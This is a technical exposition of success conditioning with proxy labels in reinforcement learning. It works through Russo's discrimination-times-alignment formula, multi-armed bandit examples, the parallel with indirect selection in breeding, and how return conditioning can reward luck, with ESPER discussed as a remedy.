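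The second and third proxies have the same ranking accuracy because each swaps one pair of arms. The second swaps 0.8 and 0.9, which does almost no harm. The third swaps 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the return below 0.6 even though this proxy correctly identifies the best arm. Ranking accuracy counts both mistakes equally, whereas alignment accounts for the size of the gap. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that errors in ranking pairs and squared errors in value are also not comparable in general. The choice of test cases matters too. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), ranking accuracy on a standard benchmark was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better language model.

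A highly aligned proxy can still rank the wrong arm first, as the second proxy does despite a correlation of 0.97. This hardly matters for a single round of success conditioning, which spreads probability over all the good arms, but using the proxy to pick one arm would earn 0.8 instead of 0.9. The relevant quantity for that choice is the proxy's error in estimating the gap between its top-rated arm and the true best. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves that the loss from picking the top-rated option is at most this error. Here the true gap is 0.1 in favour of the third arm and the proxy gap is 0.1 in favour of the second, so the error is 0.2 and the actual loss of 0.1 is within the bound. In the earlier example with the rare arm, alignment was almost as high, at 0.95, but the error in the gap was 1.0 and picking the top-rated arm lost the entire 0.8.

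## The rule that combines discrimination and alignment

A proxy can rank the actions well and still change the policy too little to matter, or it can change the policy a great deal in the wrong direction. In his Proposition 7.1, Russo shows that discrimination and alignment combine by multiplication:

gain from the proxy / gain from the faithful label = (proxy discrimination / faithful discrimination) × alignment

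Both gains are changes in the average true return after one round of success conditioning, starting from the same behaviour policy. For a bandit, the formula is exact for any distribution of returns.

### Deriving the formula

Let A(a) = Q(a) − V be an action's true advantage, and A'(a) = Q'(a) − V' its advantage under the proxy. Conditioning on the proxy multiplies each action's probability by Q'/V', so the new probability of action a is

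π(a) × (1 + A'(a) / V')

The true gain is the average of A(a) under these new probabilities. Multiplying out gives two sums:

gain from the proxy = sum of π(a) × A(a) + sum of π(a) × A(a) × A'(a) / V'

The first sum is zero because advantages average to zero under the behaviour policy. For the same reason, the sum of π(a) × A(a) × A'(a) is the covariance of Q and Q'. This leaves

gain from the proxy = covariance of Q and Q' / V'

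If the proxy is the faithful label itself, the covariance becomes the variance of Q, V' becomes V, and the result is the gain found earlier, the variance of Q divided by V. Dividing the first gain by the second gives

(covariance of Q and Q' / V') × (V / variance of Q)

By the definition of alignment, the covariance equals alignment × standard deviation of Q × standard deviation of Q'. One standard deviation of Q cancels against the variance, leaving alignment × (standard deviation of Q' / V') / (standard deviation of Q / V), which is the formula. The result is correct, but the proof in Russo's appendix has a misprint in the line that introduces the correlation. That line divides by the proxy's standard deviation twice, and one of the two should be the faithful objective's.

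Dividing the proxy's gain by V instead gives the relative improvement in the true return:

relative gain = alignment × √(I × I')

With the faithful label, alignment is 1 and I' equals I, so the relative gain is I, as before. With a proxy, the two influences count equally. If all the actions are equally good, I is zero and no proxy can raise the return, however sharply it separates the actions, because it can only move probability between actions of the same value.

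### The break-even point

The proxy beats the faithful label when

alignment > faithful discrimination / proxy discrimination

A proxy with twice the discrimination of the faithful label needs an alignment above 0.5 to beat it, and one with five times the discrimination needs an alignment above 0.2. If alignment is positive but below the break-even point, the proxy still improves the policy, though less than the faithful label would. If alignment is negative, higher discrimination makes the damage worse. A proxy that discriminates less than the faithful label cannot beat it, because alignment cannot exceed 1.

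The ratio of the gains in Russo's formula equals the slope of the least-squares line of Q'/V' against Q/V, with each action weighted by its probability. Q'/V' and Q/V are the action's values relative to their averages. The proxy therefore does better if an action whose true value is 10% above average tends to have a proxy success rate more than 10% above average.

With two arms, only discrimination affects the size of the ratio. For the steady and erratic arms, a threshold of 0.5 raises discrimination from 0.33 to 0.54, so the gain is 0.081, or 1.6 times the faithful gain of 0.05. A threshold of 0.84 raises discrimination to 1 but has an alignment of −1, so the return falls by 0.15, three times the faithful gain.

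A large ratio does not imply a large gain. For the arms with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, a proxy that only the better arm can satisfy has 100 times the discrimination of the faithful label, and so 100 times the gain. But the gain is only 0.005, because the better arm's return is only that much higher than the average.

If alignment is positive, one round in a bandit always meets the safety condition of Laidlaw and colleagues, because the round raises the proxy success rate by √χ² standard deviations and the condition requires an increase of only √((1 − r²) × χ²).

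### Two proxies for the same three actions

Suppose a policy takes three actions equally often, and their true values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The following calculations compare the faithful label with two proxies that discriminate more than four times as strongly:

| Success label | Action values | Discrimination | Alignment | New probabilities | Change in true return | Ratio to faithful gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
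| Faithful | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.163 | 1 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | +0.0133 | 1 |
| First proxy | 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.720 | 0.76 | 0.22, 0.11, 0.67 | +0.0444 | 3.33 |
| Second proxy | 0.30, 0.01, 0.20 | 0.708 | −0.34 | 0.59, 0.02, 0.39 | −0.0196 | −1.47 |

For the first proxy, V' is 0.15, and the three actions' proxy values differ from it by −0.05, −0.10 and +0.15. Their true advantages are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The covariance is (0.005 + 0 + 0.015)/3 = 0.00667, and dividing by 0.15 gives a gain of 0.0444. The formula gives the same answer, since the proxy has 4.41 times the faithful objective's discrimination and an alignment of 0.76, which makes its gain 4.41 × 0.76 = 3.33 times as large.

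This proxy puts the two worse actions in the wrong order, which reduces the gain. If their proxy values were swapped, the gain would be 0.011 higher, at 0.0556. That difference is almost as large as the entire faithful gain, but the proxy's discrimination more than makes up for it.

The second proxy has 4.33 times the discrimination of the faithful label but lowers the return from 0.5 to 0.48. It correctly places the best action above the middle one, but the middle action has a true advantage of zero and so drops out of the covariance. The sign of the gain therefore depends only on whether the best action succeeds more often than the worst. The best and worst actions have success rates of 0.30 and 0.10 under the first proxy, and 0.20 and 0.30 under the second.

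How far the policy moves would not distinguish the two proxies. With a proxy, the chi-squared distance equals the relative improvement in the proxy success rate, not in the true return. The distance is 0.52 for the first proxy and 0.50 for the second, but the true return rises by 8.9% under one and falls by 3.9% under the other.

The ratio of 3.33 also depends on the zero point of the true return. If no return could fall below 0.35, subtracting 0.35 from every return before drawing the faithful labels would raise the faithful gain to 0.00667/0.15 = 0.0444, equal to the first proxy's gain. The proxy's gain would stay the same, because subtracting a constant from the returns doesn't change the covariance.

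### Imperfect fitting, limited data and further rounds

A trained model only approximates the exact policy that the formula describes. Russo shows that if the model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most √(M × Δ/2). M depends on how much more often the exact policy reaches some situation than the successful examples did. It equals 1 when actions fully determine what happens next, as in text generation.

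The proof limits how far the whole distribution of trajectories can shift, so the same bound applies to the true return when a proxy defined success. In the three-action example, the faithful objective's gain of 0.0133 is certain to remain positive only if the excess loss is below about 0.00036. The first proxy's gain of 0.0444 is certain to remain positive for an excess loss of up to 0.0040, eleven times as much. Most fitting errors will do less harm than this worst case, but a larger gain can withstand larger errors.

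In a bandit, a strict proxy keeps its advantage even though it yields fewer successes to imitate. Suppose the developer sets each arm's new probability to its share of the observed successes. The probability that any given success came from a particular arm equals the probability that the success-conditioned policy gives that arm. The expected gain therefore follows the formula as long as there is at least one success.

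Fewer successes make the result more variable. From 100 trials of the three actions, a developer can expect about 50 successes under the faithful label and 15 under the first proxy. Yet the new policy turns out worse than the old one about one time in ten with the faithful label and about one time in fifty with the proxy, because two-thirds of the proxy's successes come from the best action. This advantage disappears when successes become too rare, since a proxy that passes one trial in a thousand would usually leave nothing to imitate after 100 trials.

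The formula covers only one round, because discrimination and alignment are calculated over the current policy's actions and change when the policy does. After one round with the first proxy, the proxy's alignment rises to 0.89 and its discrimination falls to 0.45. A second round with the same proxy would gain 2.6 times as much as a faithful round from the same starting point, compared with 3.33 times in the first round.

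A proxy's only advantage may also be speed. Brun and Sun prove that repeated conditioning on the faithful label converges to the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy already takes. In this example, the faithful label needs 26 rounds to choose the best action at least 99% of the time, and the first proxy needs 5. This saves a lot of work if each round requires collecting new data and training a new model, but someone who can run enough rounds will reach the same policy without the proxy.

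### Tasks with many situations

In longer tasks, the formula holds in each situation separately, for the gain from using the new policy for one action. To estimate the total, multiply each situation's gain by the average number of times the behaviour policy reaches that situation, and add the results. Combining Proposition 7.1 with Russo's formula for how often successful trajectories visit each situation gives

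relative gain, to first order = sum over situations of visits × alignment × √(I × I')

where "visits" is the average number of times a trajectory that succeeds under the faithful label passes through the situation.

This is a first-order estimate because the new policy reaches different situations from the behaviour policy. The performance difference lemma, a standard result, gives the exact total by multiplying each situation's gain by the number of times the new policy reaches it, then adding the results. The no-harm guarantee therefore extends to a proxy whose alignment is never negative, since the gain is then zero or positive in every situation. But a single situation with negative alignment removes the guarantee, even if the behaviour policy rarely reaches it, because the new policy may reach it often.

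For example, suppose a task begins with a choice between stopping, which gives a return of 0.4, and continuing to a choice between the steady and erratic arms. The behaviour policy continues 10% of the time and then picks each arm with equal probability, so its average return is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.405. Let success mean a return above 0.84. All the successes come from continuing and then pulling the erratic arm, so the new policy always does both.

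At the first choice, the proxy is perfectly aligned. Continuing is worth 0.45 under the behaviour policy, and always continuing gains 0.045. At the second choice, alignment is −1, and always pulling the erratic arm loses 0.15. The behaviour policy reaches the arms one time in ten, so the first-order estimate of the change in return is 0.045 − 0.1 × 0.15 = +0.03. But the new policy reaches them every time, so the true change is 0.045 − 0.15 = −0.105, lowering the return to 0.30.

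A smaller step would have been safe here. If the developer mixes 10% of the new policy with 90% of the old one at each choice, the mixture reaches the arms 19% of the time. The return then rises by 0.1 × 0.045 − 0.19 × 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.0017.

Positive alignment in every situation keeps the true return from falling, but it does not determine which label is better overall. The two new policies visit different situations, so a proxy can be the better label in each situation and still produce the worse final policy.

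### Indirect selection in plant and animal breeding

Breeders use a rule of the same form. To improve a trait X, a breeder can choose parents by X itself or by a correlated trait Y. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, derives the ratio between the two resulting improvements in X:

improvement from selecting on Y / improvement from selecting on X = (i_Y × h_Y) / (i_X × h_X) × r

Here i is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average, in standard deviations of the trait. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic effects that parents pass on to offspring, and h is its square root. The genetic correlation r is the correlation between the two traits' breeding values, the parts of each trait that an individual can pass on.

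Selecting on a trait for one generation improves it by i × h standard deviations of its breeding values. Discrimination corresponds to i × h in success conditioning, because one round with the faithful label raises the average of Q by exactly the label's discrimination, measured in standard deviations of Q. Alignment corresponds to the genetic correlation.

Walsh gives two circumstances in which selecting on Y works better. The breeder may be able to select more intensely on Y, for instance because both sexes show Y but only one shows X. Or Y may be more heritable and have a high genetic correlation with X, as can happen when X is hard to measure precisely. The second case is closer to a proxy that separates actions more clearly than the true return does.

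The two rules match because both rest on the Robertson–Price identity. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) states this identity as the change that selection makes in a trait's average being equal to the trait's covariance with relative fitness. In success conditioning, the trait is Q and relative fitness is Q'/V', so the change in average Q is the covariance of Q and Q', divided by V'. This is the main step in the derivation above. The breeders' formula needs further assumptions about how traits pass to offspring, but Russo's formula does not because exact success conditioning copies actions without error.

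According to *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, the opportunity for selection, which is the biological counterpart of influence, limits the change in fitness and in every other trait, measured in standard deviations. In success conditioning, a proxy can therefore raise the true return by at most √I' standard deviations of Q, and it reaches this limit only when alignment is 1.

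Field data give some idea of how often selecting on a proxy works better than selecting on the objective itself. In *Legume breeding for intercropping is indispensable*, Annicchiarico and Calastri (2026) consider legumes grown in mixtures with grasses or cereals. Breeders usually select these legumes by their yield when grown alone, as a proxy for their yield in the mixture. Assuming equal selection intensity, they calculate the predicted ratio for ten data sets. It averages 0.61 and exceeds 1 only once, for cowpea grown with sorghum, where the heritability of yield was 0.80 alone and 0.49 in the mixture, the correlation was 0.83, and the ratio was 1.07. One of the other printed ratios, 0.58 for white clover with a hybrid bermudagrass, does not match its inputs, which give 0.83, but correcting it raises the average only to 0.63.

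A sharper proxy can still be worse than selecting on the target directly, as with white clover grown with common bermudagrass. The heritability of clover yield was 0.72 when grown alone and 0.35 in the mixture, so the proxy was 1.43 times as sharp and needed a genetic correlation above 0.70 to do better than direct selection. The correlation was only 0.53, so the predicted gain from selecting on the proxy was 0.76 times the gain from direct selection. In most of the other data sets, the proxy was about as heritable as the target or less so, which left little or no advantage in sharpness to offset its imperfect correlation. All these ratios are predictions from the formula, not results from breeding the plants both ways and comparing them.

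Breeders also account for how long each round of selection takes. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* uses the same ratio to compare selection on genetic predictions with selection on the plants' observed traits, then adjusts it for the number of years each round takes. A criterion that produces less gain per round can produce more per year if its rounds are shorter. The same adjustment would apply to a proxy label that is cheaper or quicker to obtain than the true return.

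In all these calculations, r must be the correlation between the parts of the traits that offspring inherit, which can differ greatly from the correlation between the observed traits. Hajduk and colleagues studied 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks after leaving the nest, and both mass and survival were partly heritable, but their estimated genetic association was indistinguishable from zero. Part of the observed association arose because mass and survival rose and fell together within and between years. A breeder who relied on the observed association would expect selection for survival to produce heavier birds. Similarly, someone who compared a proxy with the true return pull by pull could expect a gain that the choice of arm cannot deliver.

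## A bandit with one good arm and ninety-nine erratic ones

Russo illustrates his formula with a bandit that has 100 arms, which the behaviour policy pulls equally often. One arm gives a high, steady reward, and the other 99 give rewards that are lower on average but erratic. Depending on the threshold, using return thresholding as the proxy can improve the policy much more than the faithful label does, improve it less, or make it worse.

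### The arms and their payoffs

Each arm draws its payoffs from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The probability density at a payoff y is proportional to

y^(α − 1) × (1 − y)^(β − 1)

and the average payoff is α/(α + β). If both parameters are above 1, the density has a single peak. If both are below 1, the exponents are negative and the density rises towards both ends, so very low and very high payoffs are common.

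The good arm's payoffs follow Beta(18, 2). They average 18/20 = 0.9 and stay close to that, with a standard deviation of 0.065. The erratic arms follow Beta(*a*, *a*), where Russo picks *a* separately for each arm, uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7. Equal parameters make the distribution symmetric, so every erratic arm averages exactly 0.5. Payoffs fall near 0 or 1 more often when *a* is smaller. When *a* is 0.3, 57% of payoffs are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 30% when *a* is 0.7.

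The behaviour policy's average return is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.504. Conditioning on the faithful label multiplies the good arm's probability by 0.9/0.504, from 1% to 1.79%, which raises the average return to 0.5071. The erratic arms sometimes return almost nothing, so there is no guaranteed minimum return to subtract.

Since every other arm averages 0.5, the average return of any new policy is

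0.5 + 0.4 × probability of the good arm

A label is therefore better than another exactly when it gives the good arm a higher probability.

### Calculating the result for a threshold of 0.84

The calculation is simplest if all 99 erratic arms have a = 0.5. The chance that one of them pays more than a threshold t is then

1 − (2/π) × arcsin(√t)

For t = 0.84, √t is 0.9165 and its arcsine is 1.1593 radians. Multiplying by 2/π gives 0.738, so an erratic arm succeeds with probability 0.262.

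For the good arm, the chance of exceeding t is

1 − 19 × t^18 × (1 − t) − t^19

This formula holds because a Beta(18, 2) payoff has the same distribution as the second-largest of 19 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second-largest is at most t if exactly 18 of the numbers are at most t, which has probability 19 × t^18 × (1 − t), or if all 19 are, which has probability t^19. For t = 0.84 these probabilities are 0.132 and 0.036, so the good arm succeeds with probability 1 − 0.132 − 0.036 = 0.832.

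The overall success rate is 0.01 × 0.832 + 0.99 × 0.262 = 0.268. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success raises the good arm's probability from 1% to 0.00832/0.268, or 3.1%. The average return rises by 0.0084 to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.031 = 0.5124. This gain from the threshold is 2.68 times the faithful label's gain of 0.0031.

### Results across thresholds

Russo plots alignment and improvement against the threshold but doesn't give the exact values. In his graph, a range of moderate to high thresholds performs much better than the faithful label. At higher thresholds, alignment worsens and the improvement eventually turns negative.

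The following table gives values calculated from his set-up, using the average over all shapes from a = 0.3 to a = 0.7. Discrimination and gain are relative to the faithful label.

| Success label | Success rate, good arm | Average success rate, erratic arms | Relative discrimination | Alignment | Relative gain | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5071 |
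| Return above 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.5079 |
| Return above 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.18 | 0.95 | 2.07 | 0.5105 |
| Return above 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 3.06 | 0.86 | 2.64 | 0.5123 |
| Return above 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 3.12 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.5109 |
| Return above 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.5065 |
| Return above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 5.65 | −0.18 | −1.00 | 0.5009 |

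The best threshold is close to 0.84. Any threshold between about 0.41 and 0.945 beats the faithful label, and harm begins just under 0.97. A particular draw of 99 shapes would typically change the relative gains by 0.05 or less.

The threshold with the highest discrimination, 0.99, is the worst choice in the table because it is the only one that makes the policy worse.

In this bandit, the relative gain is also the product of two simpler ratios. All the erratic arms have the same true value, so only the difference between the good arm and the others contributes to the covariance in Russo's formula. This gives

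relative gain = (difference in success rates / 0.4) × (0.504 / overall success rate)

where 0.4 and 0.504 are the corresponding numbers for the faithful label. At a threshold of 0.84, the difference between the good arm's success rate and the others' is 0.57, or 1.42 times as large as under the faithful label. The overall success rate is 0.27, which makes the second ratio 1.86, and 1.42 × 1.86 = 2.64. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from making success rarer.

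At 0.95 success is rarer still, and the second ratio reaches 3.36. But the difference in success rates has shrunk to 0.10, a quarter of its original size, so the gain is only 0.81 times the faithful gain. At 0.99 the difference is −0.055, and the second ratio of 7.2 makes the loss larger.

Developers who keep a fixed share of the best attempts face the same limits. The best threshold here keeps about the top 27% of pulls. Keeping less than about 16% does worse than the faithful label, and keeping less than about 12% makes the policy worse than before. For example, a top-10% filter would lower the average return from 0.504 to about 0.5025.

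The distance between the old and new policies would not reveal the problem either, since it depends on the proxy's success rate and not the true return. With a threshold of 0.99, the chi-squared distance is 0.20, which is 32 times the distance under the faithful label, but the true return falls by 0.6%.

### Why alignment declines gradually

If all the erratic arms had the same shape, each label would have only two action values, one for the good arm and one for the rest. Alignment could then only be +1 or −1, as in a bandit with two arms. With a = 0.5 for every erratic arm, alignment would stay at +1 until the threshold reached just under 0.97, then drop to −1 as the good arm's success rate fell below the others'.

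Russo's erratic arms are equally good but differ in shape, so high thresholds give them different success rates. At 0.84, an arm with a = 0.3 succeeds 33% of the time and an arm with a = 0.7 succeeds 21% of the time. These differences raise discrimination without raising the true return, but they also lower alignment, and the two effects cancel exactly. The mixture of shapes therefore gives nearly the same gain at 0.84 as the calculation with identical arms (2.64 instead of 2.68), although its alignment is 0.86 instead of 1. The gains differ slightly because the average success rate over all the shapes is slightly higher than the rate at a = 0.5.

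In this bandit, alignment squared is the share of the variance in proxy values that comes from the difference between the good arm and the erratic ones. That share is 90% at a threshold of 0.70, 74% at 0.84, 6% at 0.95 and 3% at 0.99. Nearly all of the high discrimination at 0.95 and above therefore comes from differences among the erratic arms, which have the same average return.

The proxy can rank the good arm first even when alignment is low. At 0.95, the good arm has the highest success rate of all 100 arms, 24.5% compared with at most 22.8% for any erratic arm. Someone who knew the success rates and always pulled the arm with the highest one would earn 0.9. Success conditioning earns 0.5065 with the same proxy, because it only raises the good arm's probability from 1% to 1.63%.

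At 0.99, even the least erratic of the 99 arms succeeds about twice as often as the good arm. The new policy cuts the good arm's probability to 0.2% and roughly doubles the probability of the most erratic arms.

### Asking for a particular return

Thresholding counts the highest payoffs as successes, and these come mostly from the erratic arms. A Decision Transformer can avoid this because it conditions on a specified return rather than a minimum. The calculation is the same, except that it uses probability densities at that return instead of success rates.

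At a return of 0.9, the good arm's density is 342 × 0.9^17 × 0.1 = 5.7, while the erratic arms' average density is 1.04. Conditioning on a return of 0.9 raises the good arm's probability to 5.3% and the average return to 0.521. This gain in return is 5.4 times the faithful gain and about double the gain from the best threshold. Conditioning on a return of exactly 1 would reduce the good arm's probability to zero, since its density there is zero.

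But choosing 0.9 requires knowing roughly what reward the good arm gives, and someone who knows that might not need to train on successes at all.

### Comparison with better methods

One round with the best threshold, 0.84, raises the average return 2.64 times as much as one round with the faithful label, but both leave the policy almost unchanged. Always pulling the good arm would raise the average return from 0.504 to 0.9. One round closes 2.1% of that gap with the threshold and 0.8% with the faithful label.

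Success conditioning could close the whole gap with a different label. If only pulls of the good arm counted as successes, the new policy would pull that arm every time, and the gain would be 0.396/0.00314 = 126 times the faithful gain. This label has 126 times the discrimination of the faithful label and an alignment of 1, but it requires knowing in advance which arm is good.

A learner can also find the good arm from the true returns, without a proxy, by pulling each arm ten times and choosing the one with the highest average. Over ten pulls, a typical erratic arm's average has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.11, while the good arm's has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An erratic arm would need an average about 3.5 standard deviations above its mean to win. One of the 99 will occasionally manage this, but the good arm should win about 99% of the time, by a rough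 estimate. After these 1,000 pulls, the learner would usually earn an average of 0.9 per pull, while a learner that copied its successes once would still earn about 0.51.

*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses this procedure of pulling all arms equally often and then choosing the one with the best average. It measures failure by simple regret, the difference between the true average returns of the best arm and the chosen arm. For any given set of arms, expected simple regret falls exponentially as the number of pulls grows, because a worse arm is chosen only if its observed average exceeds the best arm's. A bound that holds for every possible set of arms is much weaker, shrinking roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pulls. Russo's bandit is an easy case for averaging because the good arm's average return is far higher than the others'.

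Of the same 1,000 pulls, about 271 succeed at a threshold of 0.84, and only 8 of those come from the good arm. The new policy therefore pulls the good arm about 3% of the time, even though every pull it copies had a reward above 0.84. Yet the good arm succeeded in 8 of its 10 pulls, while a typical erratic arm succeeded in 2 or 3 of its 10. Success conditioning copies each arm's share of the successes, which depends partly on how often the behaviour policy pulled that arm. Averaging over each arm's pulls removes that dependence.

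So the threshold beats conditioning on the true return once, but not every way of using the true return. Even conditioning on it repeatedly would eventually reach the good arm, by the convergence result of Brun and Sun.

Averaging is less useful when the same choice rarely comes up twice. A language model faces an enormous number of situations, each with thousands of possible next tokens, so nobody can try every token ten times in each one. Training on successes can still help, because the model generalises from one situation to another. The difference between the faithful label and the threshold may then matter more than in this bandit, but we can't tell from this example how large the advantage would be.

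### Starting with a better policy

A proxy can do little harm in Russo's example because the behaviour policy rarely pulls the good arm. Even if a proxy removed that arm completely, the average return would fall only from 0.504 to 0.5. In the next table, the arms are the same, but the behaviour policy pulls the good one more often and splits the remaining probability equally among the erratic ones.

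| Initial probability of the good arm | Initial average return | Change with faithful label | Change with threshold 0.84 | Change with threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.504 | +0.003 | +0.008 | −0.003 |
| 10% | 0.54 | +0.027 | +0.063 | −0.031 |
| 50% | 0.70 | +0.057 | +0.103 | −0.129 |

For a policy that pulls the good arm half the time, the threshold of 0.84 gains 1.8 times as much as the faithful label. Its relative advantage is smaller than before because the good arm now accounts for much of the average success rate, so a stricter threshold no longer makes success as rare. The threshold of 0.99, which does almost no damage to a poor policy, loses more than twice what the faithful label gains when applied to this better one.

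### If the erratic arms were not equally good

Russo's example also favours thresholds because the 99 erratic arms all average 0.5. A threshold of 0.84 moves probability from the less erratic of these arms towards the more erratic ones, but this does not reduce the average reward.

Suppose instead that the most erratic arms also had the lowest average payoffs. Averages can vary without changing success rates, because a payoff below the threshold counts as a failure whether it is 0.1 or 0.6. Suppose the averages of the 99 arms have a standard deviation of 0.05 and fall linearly as the success rate rises. They then range from about 0.58 for the least erratic arms to 0.40 for the most erratic.

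The difference between the good arm and the others still contributes 0.00224 to the covariance, but the differences among the erratic arms now contribute −0.00165. The total is 0.0006, and dividing it by the success rate of 0.271 gives a gain of 0.0022 for the threshold, down from 0.0083. The gain from the faithful label rises from 0.0031 to 0.0081, because the label now also moves probability towards the better arms among the 99.

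The threshold's advantage disappears once the standard deviation of the averages reaches about 0.03. This is small compared with the 0.4 gap between the good arm and the rest, but the behaviour policy spends 99% of its pulls on the erratic arms, so slight mistakes about them add up. In a real task, many mediocre actions are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the benefit of a threshold depends partly on whether the more erratic ones tend to be better or worse.

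### If the good arm is the erratic one

High thresholds work very differently if the good arm is the erratic one. Suppose the rewards of the other 99 arms follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a single peak there, and the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The good arm then exceeds any threshold t between 0 and 1 with probability 0.6, while each other arm exceeds it with probability 1 − 3t² + 2t³.

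The behaviour policy again pulls all 100 arms equally often and earns 0.501 on average. The faithful label raises the good arm's probability from 1% to 1.2%. It would do the same if the good arm paid 0.6 every time, because it depends only on the arms' averages. The threshold results depend on the shapes as well:

| Threshold | Success rate, good arm | Success rate, other arms | New probability of the good arm | Relative gain |
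|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.8% | −1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2% | 1 |
| 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 8.1% | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.007 | 46% | 225 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 95% | 477 |

Low thresholds are now the harmful ones, because below about 0.43 the steadier arms succeed more often than the good one, so the proxy moves probability away from it. Above 0.43, the gain grows steadily with the threshold. At 0.99, one round comes close to always pulling the good arm, and the average return rises from 0.501 to 0.595. But only about 6 pulls in 1,000 succeed at that threshold, so a developer needs much more data to get enough successes to copy.

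A threshold of 0.99 thus nearly solves this bandit but makes the policy worse in Russo's. In both bandits, the average return starts close to 0.5 and one arm is better than all the others. To choose a threshold, a developer would need to know whether the highest payoffs come mainly from the better actions or from erratic ones that are worse on average.

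## Why a high threshold can reward luck

A trajectory usually succeeds partly because of the policy's actions and partly because of chance. Success conditioning selects for both, but the new policy can repeat only the actions. In Russo's bandit, the pulls that exceed a threshold of 0.84 have an average reward of about 0.94, compared with 0.504 for all pulls. The policy that copies them averages only 0.512, so it keeps about 2% of the apparent gain. The rest came from arms whose rewards vary widely and happened to be high on those pulls.

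In longer tasks, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of what happens next. Good actions and favourable events are both more common than usual among successful trajectories. The new policy adopts the action probabilities found in those trajectories, but the environment's probabilities stay the same. Russo therefore warns against confusing the situations that successful trajectories pass through with those that the new policy will reach.

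Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give an extreme example. One action always returns 10, and another returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. Every trajectory with a return of 100 contains the second action, so a policy that copies those trajectories always chooses that action and earns 1 on average instead of 10.

### The gambling task

Several groups described this problem in 2022. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studied it in a task with a single choice among three actions. The training data come from a policy that takes each action a third of the time. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average rewards. One of these gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5.

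Suppose a developer trains a Decision Transformer on these data and asks for a return of 1. The safe action produces that return every time and the gamble half the time, so two-thirds of the matching trajectories contain the safe action and one-third contain the gamble. The policy that copies them earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not change this result, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. The trajectories with a return of 1 include none of the gamble's losses, so nothing in them distinguishes the gamble from the safe action.

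Even so, return conditioning produced a better policy than the one that collected the data. Since both gambles lose on average, the old policy's average reward was less than (0 − 2.5 + 1)/3 = −0.5. But return conditioning failed to find an action that gives a reward of 1 every time.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games that involve chance. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The learner can win by careful play, or it can gamble on stacking four pieces in that column. Half of the training games come from a nearly perfect player and half from a player that always takes this gamble. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The second game is a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. The learner gets a reward of 1 if it builds a tile worth 128.

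The table shows each method's best average score over three training runs. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) chooses actions using deliberately low estimates of their value. ESPER is Paster and colleagues' own method.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (probably 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives conflicting results for return conditioning in Connect Four. Its table lists a score of 0.8, but its text says the method never averaged more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of games. The lower figure is more plausible because a version with a simpler neural network scored 0.24. The discrepancy affects the ranking, since a score of 0.8 would put return conditioning ahead of CQL.

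In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% of the dataset to all five million steps improved ESPER but not return conditioning.

The problem had rarely shown up in earlier benchmarks. Researchers tested Decision Transformers on Atari games and simulated robots, which involve little or no chance, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again.

### Conditioning on averages

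ESPER replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of a cluster of similar trajectories. It works in three steps:

1. One neural network assigns trajectories to clusters. Its training rewards it for clusters that help predict the policy's actions and penalises it for clusters that help a second network predict how the environment will respond.
2. A third network estimates the average return in each cluster, and every trajectory gets its cluster's average as its new label.
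3. A Decision Transformer trains on the new labels in the usual way.

The penalty in the first step removes luck from the labels. If winning gambles were in one cluster and losing gambles in another, the second network could use the cluster to tell how a gamble turned out. Putting both in the same cluster avoids the penalty. In the gambling task, the clusters can then correspond to the three actions. The gamble that sometimes pays 1 gets the label −2.5 whether it won or lost, so asking for a return of 1 selects only the safe action.

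This resembles solving Russo's bandit by averaging each arm's payoffs before choosing, except that ESPER has to learn which trajectories belong together. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the second network predicts the environment poorly, and that results can vary with the clusters found and the training settings.

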